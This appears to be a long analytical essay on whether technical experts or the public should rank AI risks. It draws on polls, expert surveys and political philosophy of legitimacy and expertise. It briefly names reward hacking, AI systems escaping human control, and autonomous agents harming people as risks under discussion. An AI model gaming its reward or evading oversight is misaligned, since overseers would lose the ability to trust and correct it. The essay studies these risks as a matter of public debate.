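# Public opinion and the authority of technical experts to set priorities among AI risks

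## Who sets the agenda on AI risk, and what gives them the right

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do damage in many ways, and no government or laboratory can work on all of them at once. Some dangers attract far more research grants, new institutes and parliamentary hearings than others. For roughly a decade, technical specialists (researchers who build AI systems or study their safety, and the heads of the companies that sell them) have had much of the say over which dangers get this attention. Their most prominent warnings concern human extinction and loss of control over AI.

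Members of the public worry about AI too, but when pollsters let them answer in their own words, they often name different risks from the experts. Among Americans who rated the risks as high in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the most common reason was the loss of human abilities and connections (27%), ahead of misinformation (18%) and doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%). Most people also express concern about human survival when a pollster raises it, as 73% did in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the disagreement is mainly about which risks come first. It raises the questions of how the standing of technical experts is affected and how much public trust and participation should count in setting priorities.

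### Present harms, catastrophic risk and existential risk

Present harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as fraud, bias, lost privacy and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) specified how large when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Their highest severity rating meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to intangibles such as democratic norms.

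The researchers concede that those thresholds are not equivalent, and a purely economic shock could meet one without killing anyone. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment. A harm that people already notice at work can therefore also be a catastrophic risk, and present harms and catastrophic risks overlap more than is apparent from the public debate.

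Existential risk is narrower. It is the chance of what a 2023 survey of AI researchers called "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanence separates this class from the others, since a society can recover from a disaster that kills a million people. Estimates for this narrower class are correspondingly lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

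### The technical community

The technical community consists of people whose claim to be heard on AI risk rests on technical knowledge. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on a Pew survey of AI experts, as saying "there's no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Pew chose people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, including those who work on business and ethics, and a different selection rule would have produced a different set of expert opinions.

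AI researchers at large are the biggest group, and most of them never appear in the press. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them to name the one thing that worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The answers date from the summer of 2024, and the field changes quickly, so researchers' views may have changed since. Outsiders would count many of these researchers among the people who set the agenda, but a majority of those surveyed agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

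Safety researchers tend to put loss of control first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Later researchers turned those worries into engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. The field also owes much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the field grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety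 and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to describe a fairly small group with outsized influence on policy, held together by trust and reputation, and at some risk of everyone thinking alike.

Ethics and fairness researchers focus on systems already in use. They study biased decisions, who is accountable for them, and whether the people affected can find out how a system reached its result. Many argue that talk of existential risk draws talent, money and attention away from present harms, and that marginalized groups suffer from the delay in addressing them. Engineers, in turn, complain that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion can be too general to guide changes to a model.

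Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two, and 83% of co-author links joined people within the same category. The result depends on sorting papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers count as mixed in the same data, so the fields are probably less separate than the 83% suggests. Since the numbers of safety and ethics papers are nearly equal, a larger volume of safety research would not explain why existential risk gets more attention than bias, if it does.

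People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a definition covering any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems fits poorly with how safety researchers and organizations think and talk about their field. That definition would include research on biased hiring software. The disagreement matters in practice because whoever defines the term also decides what a safety budget can pay for.

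Company leaders have the most money and the easiest access to ministers and journalists. Their public message mixes alarm about existential risk with reassurance about jobs. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team that surveyed 4,000 researchers noted that many of those issuing existential warnings also research and build the systems. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse" in 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that executives were using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos predicted a labor shortage. Meanwhile, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs. A few remarks collected by a trade news site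 don't establish what company leaders as a group put first, but they do show why O’Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward risk assessments from people with a financial stake.

### How a technical worry becomes a public priority

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems get attention, money and political time, which is separate from deciding what to do about them. A parliament that holds a year of hearings on AI and human extinction has given that risk time that could have gone to other dangers, even if it passes no laws.

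Specialists' warnings, press coverage, funding, new institutions and legislation can come in different orders, as the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) shows. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with AI as its main topic. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article that drew wide attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, opened the next month. An open letter from AI experts followed, and then Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research program. The Cambridge centre was founded before the article drew attention to the issue, one donor was enough to fund the research program, and no electorate had to agree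 to any of these steps.

Other people can block or redirect a worry at every stage. A warning has to get past employers, who can discourage staff from speaking, and past rival experts, who can dispute it. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Such networks persuade more easily under five conditions:

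- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- Respected data exist, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The policy process is at an early or technical stage.
- The experts are credible, and more united than their competitors.

AI researchers do well on access. The split between safety and ethics works against them on unity.

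Editors decide which AI risks the press covers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a paper on the Swedish debate, cites earlier research suggesting that national media are often the most important source of the public agenda, at least in countries such as Britain and Canada. Politicians and editors also influence each other, so press coverage doesn't simply repeat what scientists say. Much of the coverage after the release of ChatGPT focused on extinction, despite objections from researchers such as Timnit Gebru.

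Donors, research agencies and company boards choose what to fund. Governments decide what a public institute is for and can later change its purpose, as Britain did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Legislators, usually under pressure from lobbyists, can narrow a bill or decline to pass it, and courts can strike down laws that do pass. Officials can also put an issue on the agenda themselves. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, although *Setting the AI Agenda* presents European legislation on AI as a response to the debate over AI risk that followed ChatGPT.

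Ordinary people enter this process late, mostly as voters. Yet the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to AI developers and governing bodies.

### Standing, trust and legitimacy

A group has standing to the extent that others treat it as worth listening to. People trust it when they expect it to be competent and honest. It has legitimacy when it has a rightful claim to shape decisions that bind others. Journalists may constantly quote a company head whose honesty most readers doubt. That person has high standing and low trust, but neither determines whether they should shape public policy.

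Part of the confusion arises because scholars use the word "legitimacy" in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its people believe that it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if something justifies its power. A poll showing that people believe a regime is legitimate does not justify its power. It is clearer to use "standing" and "trust" for what people think, and "legitimacy" for what can be justified.

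In individual care, a patient may trust a doctor completely, but the doctor's right to treat the patient comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from medical expertise, as the philosopher David Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009). If the doctor wanted to set the national health budget, medical knowledge would help in judging which treatments work, but dividing money between cancer wards and mental health clinics means weighing the needs of millions of people who never consented to this doctor's judgment. The patient could object and still trust the doctor. A health minister whom hardly anyone trusts, however, may have every right to set the budget. Estlund's reply to the expert who claims authority is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the slide from knowing to ruling the expert/boss fallacy.

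Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Reliable experts could meet this condition, but it is difficult to show that AI experts are reliable about events that have never happened.

A defender of the technical community could also reply that scientists who sign an open letter are giving a warning that binds nobody, so they need no more permission to speak than any other citizen. That seems right for the letter. The question of legitimacy gets harder when the same people advise on public spending or help draft rules, and harder still when they run companies whose choices expose everyone else to risk.

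### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists who study the European Union divide legitimacy into parts. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether citizens take part and whether government responds to them, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether policies work. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns how fairly the process between input and output runs. She described input as government by the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people.

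In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge throughput, the quality of the decision-making process, by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for low participation, and that citizens' approval can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood add that a fair process can't make up for low participation or poor results, though a bad process can discredit even good results and decisions that citizens approve of. They treat trust as a "soft" requirement of fair process, because people need to believe that officials act with integrity and without bias.

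Applied to AI, the scheme shows a weakness on each side. Technical experts mostly rest their case on output, arguing that they see dangers early, so following their priorities should leave everyone safer. That is very hard to demonstrate for existential risk, because if no disaster comes, nobody can easily tell whether the warning prevented it or was mistaken. Advocates of public participation rest their case on input, but a well-consulted public may still choose badly. A company that runs an exemplary citizens' panel and then ignores its recommendations has throughput legitimacy but little input or output legitimacy.

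### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether experts have a right to rank the risks is a question for argument, and no survey result can settle it. The rest is partly factual, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts:

- Polls can show which dangers people put first. They measure salience (what comes to mind unprompted) when the question is open, and stated worry when the pollster supplies the danger.
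- Surveys of trust can show whom people believe, which may have little to do with whose priorities they share.
- Surveys of AI researchers can show whether the prominent voices speak for the rest. They can also test how many researchers hold the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it.
- Survey experiments randomly assign people to read different texts, so they can test whether existential warnings really do crowd out concern about present harms.
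- The public record, from the 2015 open letter to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, can show who said what and who answered.
- Earlier technologies can show what happened to experts' standing after scientists or officials set the terms alone.
- Mini-publics, small groups of citizens usually chosen by lot, can show what people conclude after they have had time to learn and discuss.
- Consultations, elections and laws can show uptake, meaning a decision that changed in some traceable way because of what the public said.

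## Arguments about who should rank the risks

Ranking AI risks involves judging at least three things: how likely each harm is, how bad it would be compared with the others, and who may impose it on whom. Technical knowledge helps a lot with the first, less with the second, and hardly at all with the third. Someone can therefore accept all of the experts' factual claims and still reject their priorities.

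### How shared facts can produce different rankings

Suppose experts and the public agree on the facts about two risks. Risk A has a 90% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and risk B has a 1% chance of causing 100,000. A might be software that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments, and B a disaster involving a much more powerful AI system. The usual way to compare them is by expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A comes to 900 and B to 1,000, so B ranks first.

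Now suppose that A falls on people who never agreed to it, while the people exposed to B accepted the danger in return for some benefit. Someone who thinks harm without consent is worse might multiply A's score by 1.5. A then ranks above B, by 1,350 to 1,000, even though the estimates of probability and consequence are the same as before. Any weight above about 1.11 would put A first.

The same extra weight also applies to B if B's victims didn't consent, and hardly anyone has consented to a risk of human extinction. B then leads by 1,500 to 1,350. So people who object to imposed risks don't automatically side with those who put present harms first. They have to argue about who consented to which risks, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of that.

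Experts can help more with estimating likelihood. If the true probability of B is 2%, its expected harm doubles to 2,000, and A would need a weight above 2.2 to rank first. If it is 0.5%, A ranks first without any weight. But knowing how AI works doesn't make someone an authority on every risk on the list, because the relevant knowledge is spread across fields. AI researchers may know most about whether a system could escape human control, economists about unemployment, and fraud investigators about fraud.

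The severity of a risk is partly a factual question, and doctors and economists can estimate how many people would die or lose their jobs. But measuring a death, a lost career and a wrongful arrest on one scale requires a judgment about what matters, and people who have lived through a harm often know things about it that specialists don't. Ranking risks by expected harm is also a choice. Someone who cares most about irreversible losses could reasonably treat one loss of 100,000 units as worse than a hundred separate losses of 1,000.

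### The case for deferring to experts

The best argument for deference to experts is that some judgments take years of training, so the public has to rely on somebody. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) argues that people in Western societies readily accept this for the detection of gravitational waves, where only physicists with the right equipment or theoretical knowledge are expected to settle disputes. Politicians also have to act before scientists reach a consensus. And if the gravest warnings about AI are right, it will be too late to act once the public has experienced the danger directly.

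Deferring to experts works well for judging likelihood in a settled field, but AI risk is not a settled field. Collins and Evans describe how the small core of scientists who work directly on a disputed question, perhaps a dozen people, stay unsure for a long time because they keep hearing one another's objections. Scientists outside this core get a condensed version of the dispute and become certain sooner. The most confident person quoted in a newspaper may therefore know the dispute only second-hand.

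The public is also watching the dispute over AI risks while it is unresolved. Safety researchers and ethics researchers put different dangers first, so people can't use the advice to "defer to the experts" to choose between them. Where all the experts agree on a probability, it is reasonable to defer to them on that number, but doing so doesn't settle questions about severity or about imposing the risk on people.

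### Value judgments inside the science

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This complicates the natural compromise in which scientists supply the probabilities and the public supplies the values.

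Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas found that it also arises earlier in research, when scientists choose methods, sort data and interpret results. One of her examples is testing dioxins on laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without exposure, so researchers need a threshold for deciding that dioxins caused the extra cases. For any given test, a stricter threshold makes researchers less likely to wrongly blame dioxins for cancers but more likely to miss real effects. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error.

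People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face the same trade-off. The lower they set the bar for calling a model dangerous, the more harmless models they hold back and the fewer dangerous ones they let through. They can't learn from any measurement how to weigh those two mistakes.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. That answer seems to overlook that a scientist can give a range and explain which assumptions would change it. Douglas gives a better reply, which is that officials never see most of the choices scientists made in producing the number, so they can't correct for them.

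The argument from inductive risk is still disputed. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that its defenders have not refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi, who accused them of confusing decisions about what to believe with decisions about how to act. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original version but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, partly on the ground that public decisions differ from private ones.

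The dispute over value-free science matters less for agenda-setting than one might expect, because Rudner's opponents readily agreed that choosing which problem to study takes a value judgment. They held that this choice comes before the science and isn't part of it. So even a strict belief in value-free science is no reason to let scientists choose society's priorities. Rudner and Douglas add that values also influence the probabilities, but neither their point nor their opponents' settles whose values should count.

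### Well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer is that everyone's values should count, after people have learned the facts and listened to one another. On the definition that Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote, science is well-ordered when an ideal conversation that included all human points of view would endorse its choice of problems. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes the imagined procedure:

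1. Deliberators with different preferences revise them in the light of new information and out of respect for one another, then decide which issues to address and how much each one matters.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver the results the deliberators want.
3. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas from both sets of judgments.
4. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes.

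Kitcher considers this meeting impossible to hold, so he wants institutions that arrive at roughly the same priorities as the meeting would, by whatever route works. This standard is attractive because it rules out choices that people make from ignorance or pure self-interest, and it gives experts a large role without giving them the final vote.

Nobody knows what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would choose. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) compares them with the people John Rawls imagined choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls gave these people a short list of options and assumed that they all wanted the same basic goods, yet philosophers still argue about what they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators have a harder task, because they must represent every perspective in the world and decide how much support every research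 project gets.

Kitcher does claim to know one answer, the fair-share principle for medicine. Reiss and Kitcher (2009) argue in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* that each disease should get a share of global resources that matches its share of the suffering that diseases cause. Larroulet Philippi replies that the same deliberators might prefer to help the worst-off first, or to put equal effort into each disease. They would also have to decide how much it matters that some diseases are easier to treat than others. Even if "suffering from disease" works as a common measure within medicine, it has no obvious equivalent for comparing health with education or cosmology. Biased hiring software and loss of control over AI are about as hard to compare.

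Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no good reason to adopt Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science. But the ideal still has a more modest use. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people can recognize an improvement, such as less discrimination against women, without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, a research funder can see that a priority list is missing something if nobody harmed by a faulty algorithm helped make it.

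### Who counts as an expert, and who frames the question

Collins and Evans take up the problem of identifying the impartial experts that Kitcher's scheme needs. They think sociologists showed convincingly why technical decisions need input from beyond the certified specialists, but never said how far to extend it. Expertise has no meaning if everyone's view counts equally on a technical point, but if only people with degrees count, officials will ignore others who know the subject from experience.

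Their solution gives people with specialist knowledge, certified or not, the right to contribute to the technical side of a decision, and gives everyone, including the specialists, the right to contribute to the political side as citizens. Uncertified experts are real experts, but they belong to small groups rather than the population as a whole. For example, warehouse workers who work under an automated scheduling system every day might qualify as experts on how that system behaves.

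Collins and Evans hold that scientists have nothing special to offer outside their own specialism, so under this rule the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI would also carry no more authority than any other citizen's. The same would apply to AI researchers when they predict unemployment or the collapse of democracy, although much of the technical community's public influence depends on being treated as expert on subjects outside its specialism.

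The sociologist Brian Wynne argues in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008) that Collins and Evans misread what the public and experts disagree about. He thinks they disagree mainly about which concerns count, and much less about who knows more. When officials call a controversy about a new technology a "risk issue", they assume the public is worried only about risk. People may instead be worried about who controls the technology, what it is for, or whether they can depend on the institutions behind it.

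If a parliament wants to know the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, AI specialists are obvious people to ask. Had it asked instead who should own the systems that replace workers, it would have called different witnesses and probably ended up with different priorities. Collins and Evans could reply that their scheme treats the choice of question as political, so citizens already have a say in it. Wynne answers that the technical and political sides are never so separate in practice, and that officials then present the combination to the public as pure science.

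Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and society, also replied to Collins and Evans, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). In *Technologies of Humility*, she argues that governments need methods for dealing with what they don't know, and that officials should ask how they have defined the problem (framing), who would get hurt (vulnerability), who gains and loses (distribution), and how anyone would find out about a mistake (learning). Citizens can contribute to answering each question.

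The argument has lasted more than twenty years. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) count at least six points on which they and their current critics agree, including the need to protect expertise from political attack, and three on which they clearly disagree. On AI, Collins and Evans seem right that someone competent needs to check technical claims, and Wynne seems right that the public should first have a say in what to ask.

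### The deficit model and its critique

Wynne's point about framing also explains why the deficit model keeps coming back. If officials assume that a dispute is only about risk, and that scientists understand the risk best, they can explain public dissent only as ignorance or as a rejection of science. They then try to educate people. When that fails, they drop the model but keep those assumptions, so the model soon returns in a new form.

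In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014), Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon describe how this happened. Scientists and funders announced that they had moved from lecturing the public to talking with it. But institutions often used the new dialogues to win trust for plans they had already made, and many still treated the public as the problem. Organizers also concentrated on universities and public bodies, although most innovation happens in private companies. All three authors support public engagement, but they admit that they and other advocates may have promised too much.

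In the example of risks A and B, teaching people that B has a 1% chance of happening would not change their ranking, because they already believe it. They put A first because of how they weigh consent. An AI researcher who responds with more facts about B has misunderstood why they disagree.

The critique has limits. People sometimes get facts wrong, and Wynne accepts that scientists know more about technical questions within their training. Someone who puts the chance of B at zero because they have never heard the argument for it might well change their ranking after hearing it. Researchers can test whether a particular disagreement comes from missing facts or from different values, and neither side should assume the answer.

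### Whether AI needs more democracy

None of this shows that the public should take part directly in decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more of them. He gives five reasons:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
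- It uses up so many resources that it leads to injustice.
- It creates moral blind spots of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that its supporters care about.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct the first of these arguments, which is Himmelreich's. Participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions. It could be justified by coercion, by pervasive effects on people's lives, or by a system of cooperation that involves them. Himmelreich thinks that AI adds none of these. On his view, a court that uses sentencing software was already coercive before it bought the software, and the deep effects that people blame on AI come from the society around it.

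Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because it is built into medicine, finance and the courts. They also argue that no one can separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it, because designers' choices, such as how to define "fair", change how a system treats particular groups. The second argument is stronger. The first relies on an idea of coercion that they admit is unusual. It would make electricity coercive too, yet few people want citizens' assemblies to set technical standards for electricity.

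Himmelreich's conditions also apply to some AI risks much more than others. A program that recommends films hardly meets them. A system that could kill or disempower everyone would have as pervasive an effect as anything could, which strengthens the public's claim to a say. Researchers who believe in that danger therefore can't easily use his argument to keep the public out.

Supporters of participation also respond to objections about cost and competence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes spending in proportion to the risk. Residents would decide on objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, but not technical parameters, and experts would work within those limits. *Position* (2025) gives the public the same three tasks. This division of tasks matches the distinction between likelihood and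 the other two questions fairly well, though residents can't say whether a risk is acceptable until somebody tells them how large it is.

Himmelreich's argument is stronger when it concerns existing institutions. *Power to the People?* (2022) is sympathetic to participation but warns that exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics. Public agencies can also fail to act on what participants tell them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, camera surveillance in Detroit and the oversight of surveillance technology in Oakland. It describes agencies turning what residents told them into meeting counts, coded feedback and compliance reports, which they could file without changing anything. Of the three places, only Oakland partly avoided this.

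Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic, rather than add more participation. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight skeptical arguments that they consider tempting but mistaken, though they grant that democratization may have real drawbacks. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, emphasize the power to challenge decisions collectively. That seems more compatible with Himmelreich's view than mass participation does, because people can leave most decisions to officials and step in when something goes wrong.

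### Rare catastrophes, future people and neglected minorities

The case for deferring to specialists seems strongest for disasters that nobody has experienced. People tend to think of dangers they have experienced or read about, so without specialists an unprecedented risk might never get onto the list. But specialists have no track record on such disasters, and their rankings are most fragile here, since lowering one risk's estimate from 1% to 0.5% can change which risk ranks first.

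Before the first atomic test, the scientists of the Manhattan Project had to satisfy themselves that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know what probability they had demanded, why they thought it high enough, and whether anyone had put the question that way. The physicists were the right people to estimate the chance. But they also decided how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone else, most of whom didn't know the project existed, although their expertise in physics gave them no authority to do so.

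Future people can't answer a poll, sit on a panel or vote. Kitcher includes the perspectives of "people yet unborn" in his ideal conversation, but this is very hard to put into practice because living people have to guess what they would say. Counting future people can move B far up the ranking if B would end humanity. But whether people who never come to exist have lost anything is a question in moral philosophy, and AI researchers have no better answer to it than others do. Concern for the future also doesn't always favor existential risk, since later generations would inherit a surveillance system or a deeply unequal economy too. Experts can point out that voters neglect the future, but they have no mandate from future people to represent them.

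Majorities can neglect minorities even when everyone is well informed. Suppose that 10 people in a town of 1,000 each lose 90 units to a faulty welfare algorithm. The total is 900, the same as the expected harm of risk A, but if only the victims name it as their top worry, it gets 1% in a poll. The fair-share principle would count all 900 units. Participation doesn't reliably fix this, because organized interests can capture a public meeting and local groups can shut people out, as *The urban right to AI* acknowledges. Nor does relying on experts, since Kitcher complained that medical research, a field full of experts, favors treatments for well-off patients. A right to challenge decisions probably helps a small group more than a vote does, provided that someone pays for the lawyers and the evidence.

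### What each position would require

Most of these positions are compatible. They differ mainly in when someone outside the technical community can change the order of priorities.

| Position | What it would take in practice |
| --- | --- |
| Deference to experts | Public records of past forecasts, disclosure of financial interests, and a rule about which specialists to consult on which risk |
| Inductive risk | Advisers who give ranges and say which mistakes they tried hardest to avoid, with elected officials setting the thresholds |
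| Well-ordered science | Funders who compare their spending with the choices of citizens who have heard from scientists and from one another, with people assigned to speak for foreigners and future generations |
| Limits on who counts as an expert | Separate technical and political stages, and places in the technical stage for people who know a system from experience |
| Public framing of the question | Open-ended consultation before anyone draws up a list of risks, and officials who are free to change the question afterwards |
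| More democratic administration | Regulators who give public reasons for their priorities and answer to legislators |
| Direct participation | Pay and training for participants, and the power to refuse a system as well as to comment on it |

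## Polls on which AI risks the public puts first

Opinion polls are the usual way to find out which AI risks the public puts first. American pollsters asked about AI often in 2026 and consistently found that most people are worried. But their results support quite different rankings of the risks, largely because they asked their questions in different ways. The polls sampled only people in the United States, so they can't show whether people in other countries would put the same risks first.

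### What pollsters asked in 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. Of those surveyed, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected both equally. 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure. In a second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more, according to McClain and Park's analysis.

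In these questions, Pew asked people for a prediction about one subject at a time, so the matching figures of 71% don't show that people mind losing privacy and losing jobs equally, or that they mind either more than a risk Pew didn't ask about.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, came closer to asking about priorities. It polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and asked them how important each of several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Labow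 (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a margin of error of 2.9 points, so a small gap between human control and protecting workers could be sampling error.

Quinnipiac University Poll released its results on September 30, soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents and calls from company leaders for a slowdown. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

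Two other September polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. In a poll for The Economist on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

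The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the longest list of separate subjects, covering 13 areas of life but not human extinction. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults about seven of the areas in February and March, and 1,320 adults about the other six in June and July. It warns against ranking all 13 areas together because it asked about them at different times. The largest shares expected a negative effect on privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good (57%) than harm (16%).

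A Fox News poll of voters in April found a similar order. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 63% thought AI hurt privacy, 56% job creation and 42% the national economy. Those results don't include extinction either.

### How the form of a question makes the ranking

A pollster can ask people to rate every risk, pick one from a list, or name one in their own words. The same people, with the same opinions, can rank the risks differently depending on which question they are asked.

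Suppose ten people score four AI risks from 0 to 10, and the pollster counts a score of 8 or more as "very serious". All ten give human extinction an 8. Four of them give job loss a 10, three give lost privacy a 10, and the other three give fraud a 10. Each person gives the two remaining risks a 5.

| Question | Extinction | Job loss | Lost privacy | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How serious is each risk? (share answering "very serious") | 100% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
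| Which risk worries you most? (share naming it) | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that everyone thinks extinction is very serious, or that nobody puts it first. If the ten people had to compare extinction with each other risk in turn, most would rank extinction higher every time. Six would rank it above job loss, seven above lost privacy, and seven above fraud. It gets 0% of first places because each person fears some other risk more, but they disagree about which one.

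The choice of options also affects the result. Suppose three of ten respondents fear fraud most and extinction second, and nobody fears extinction most. If the pollster's list leaves out fraud, those three will pick extinction, and its share will rise from 0% to 30% without anybody changing their mind.

AP-NORC's results show the main weakness of ratings, which is that people can call every goal important without choosing between them. If 80% of people give human control a high rating and 80% do the same for protecting workers, at least 60% must have rated both highly. Their answers don't show which goal they would fund first. "Human control" is also vague. One person may be thinking of a system that resists being switched off, and another of an official who checks a computer's decision about welfare payments.

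Quinnipiac's two results are consistent. Since 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater danger, at least 40% were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents. People could also threaten human survival by using AI to make a weapon. The forced choice ranks two sources of harm to humanity, but it doesn't show how either ranks against job loss or lost privacy.

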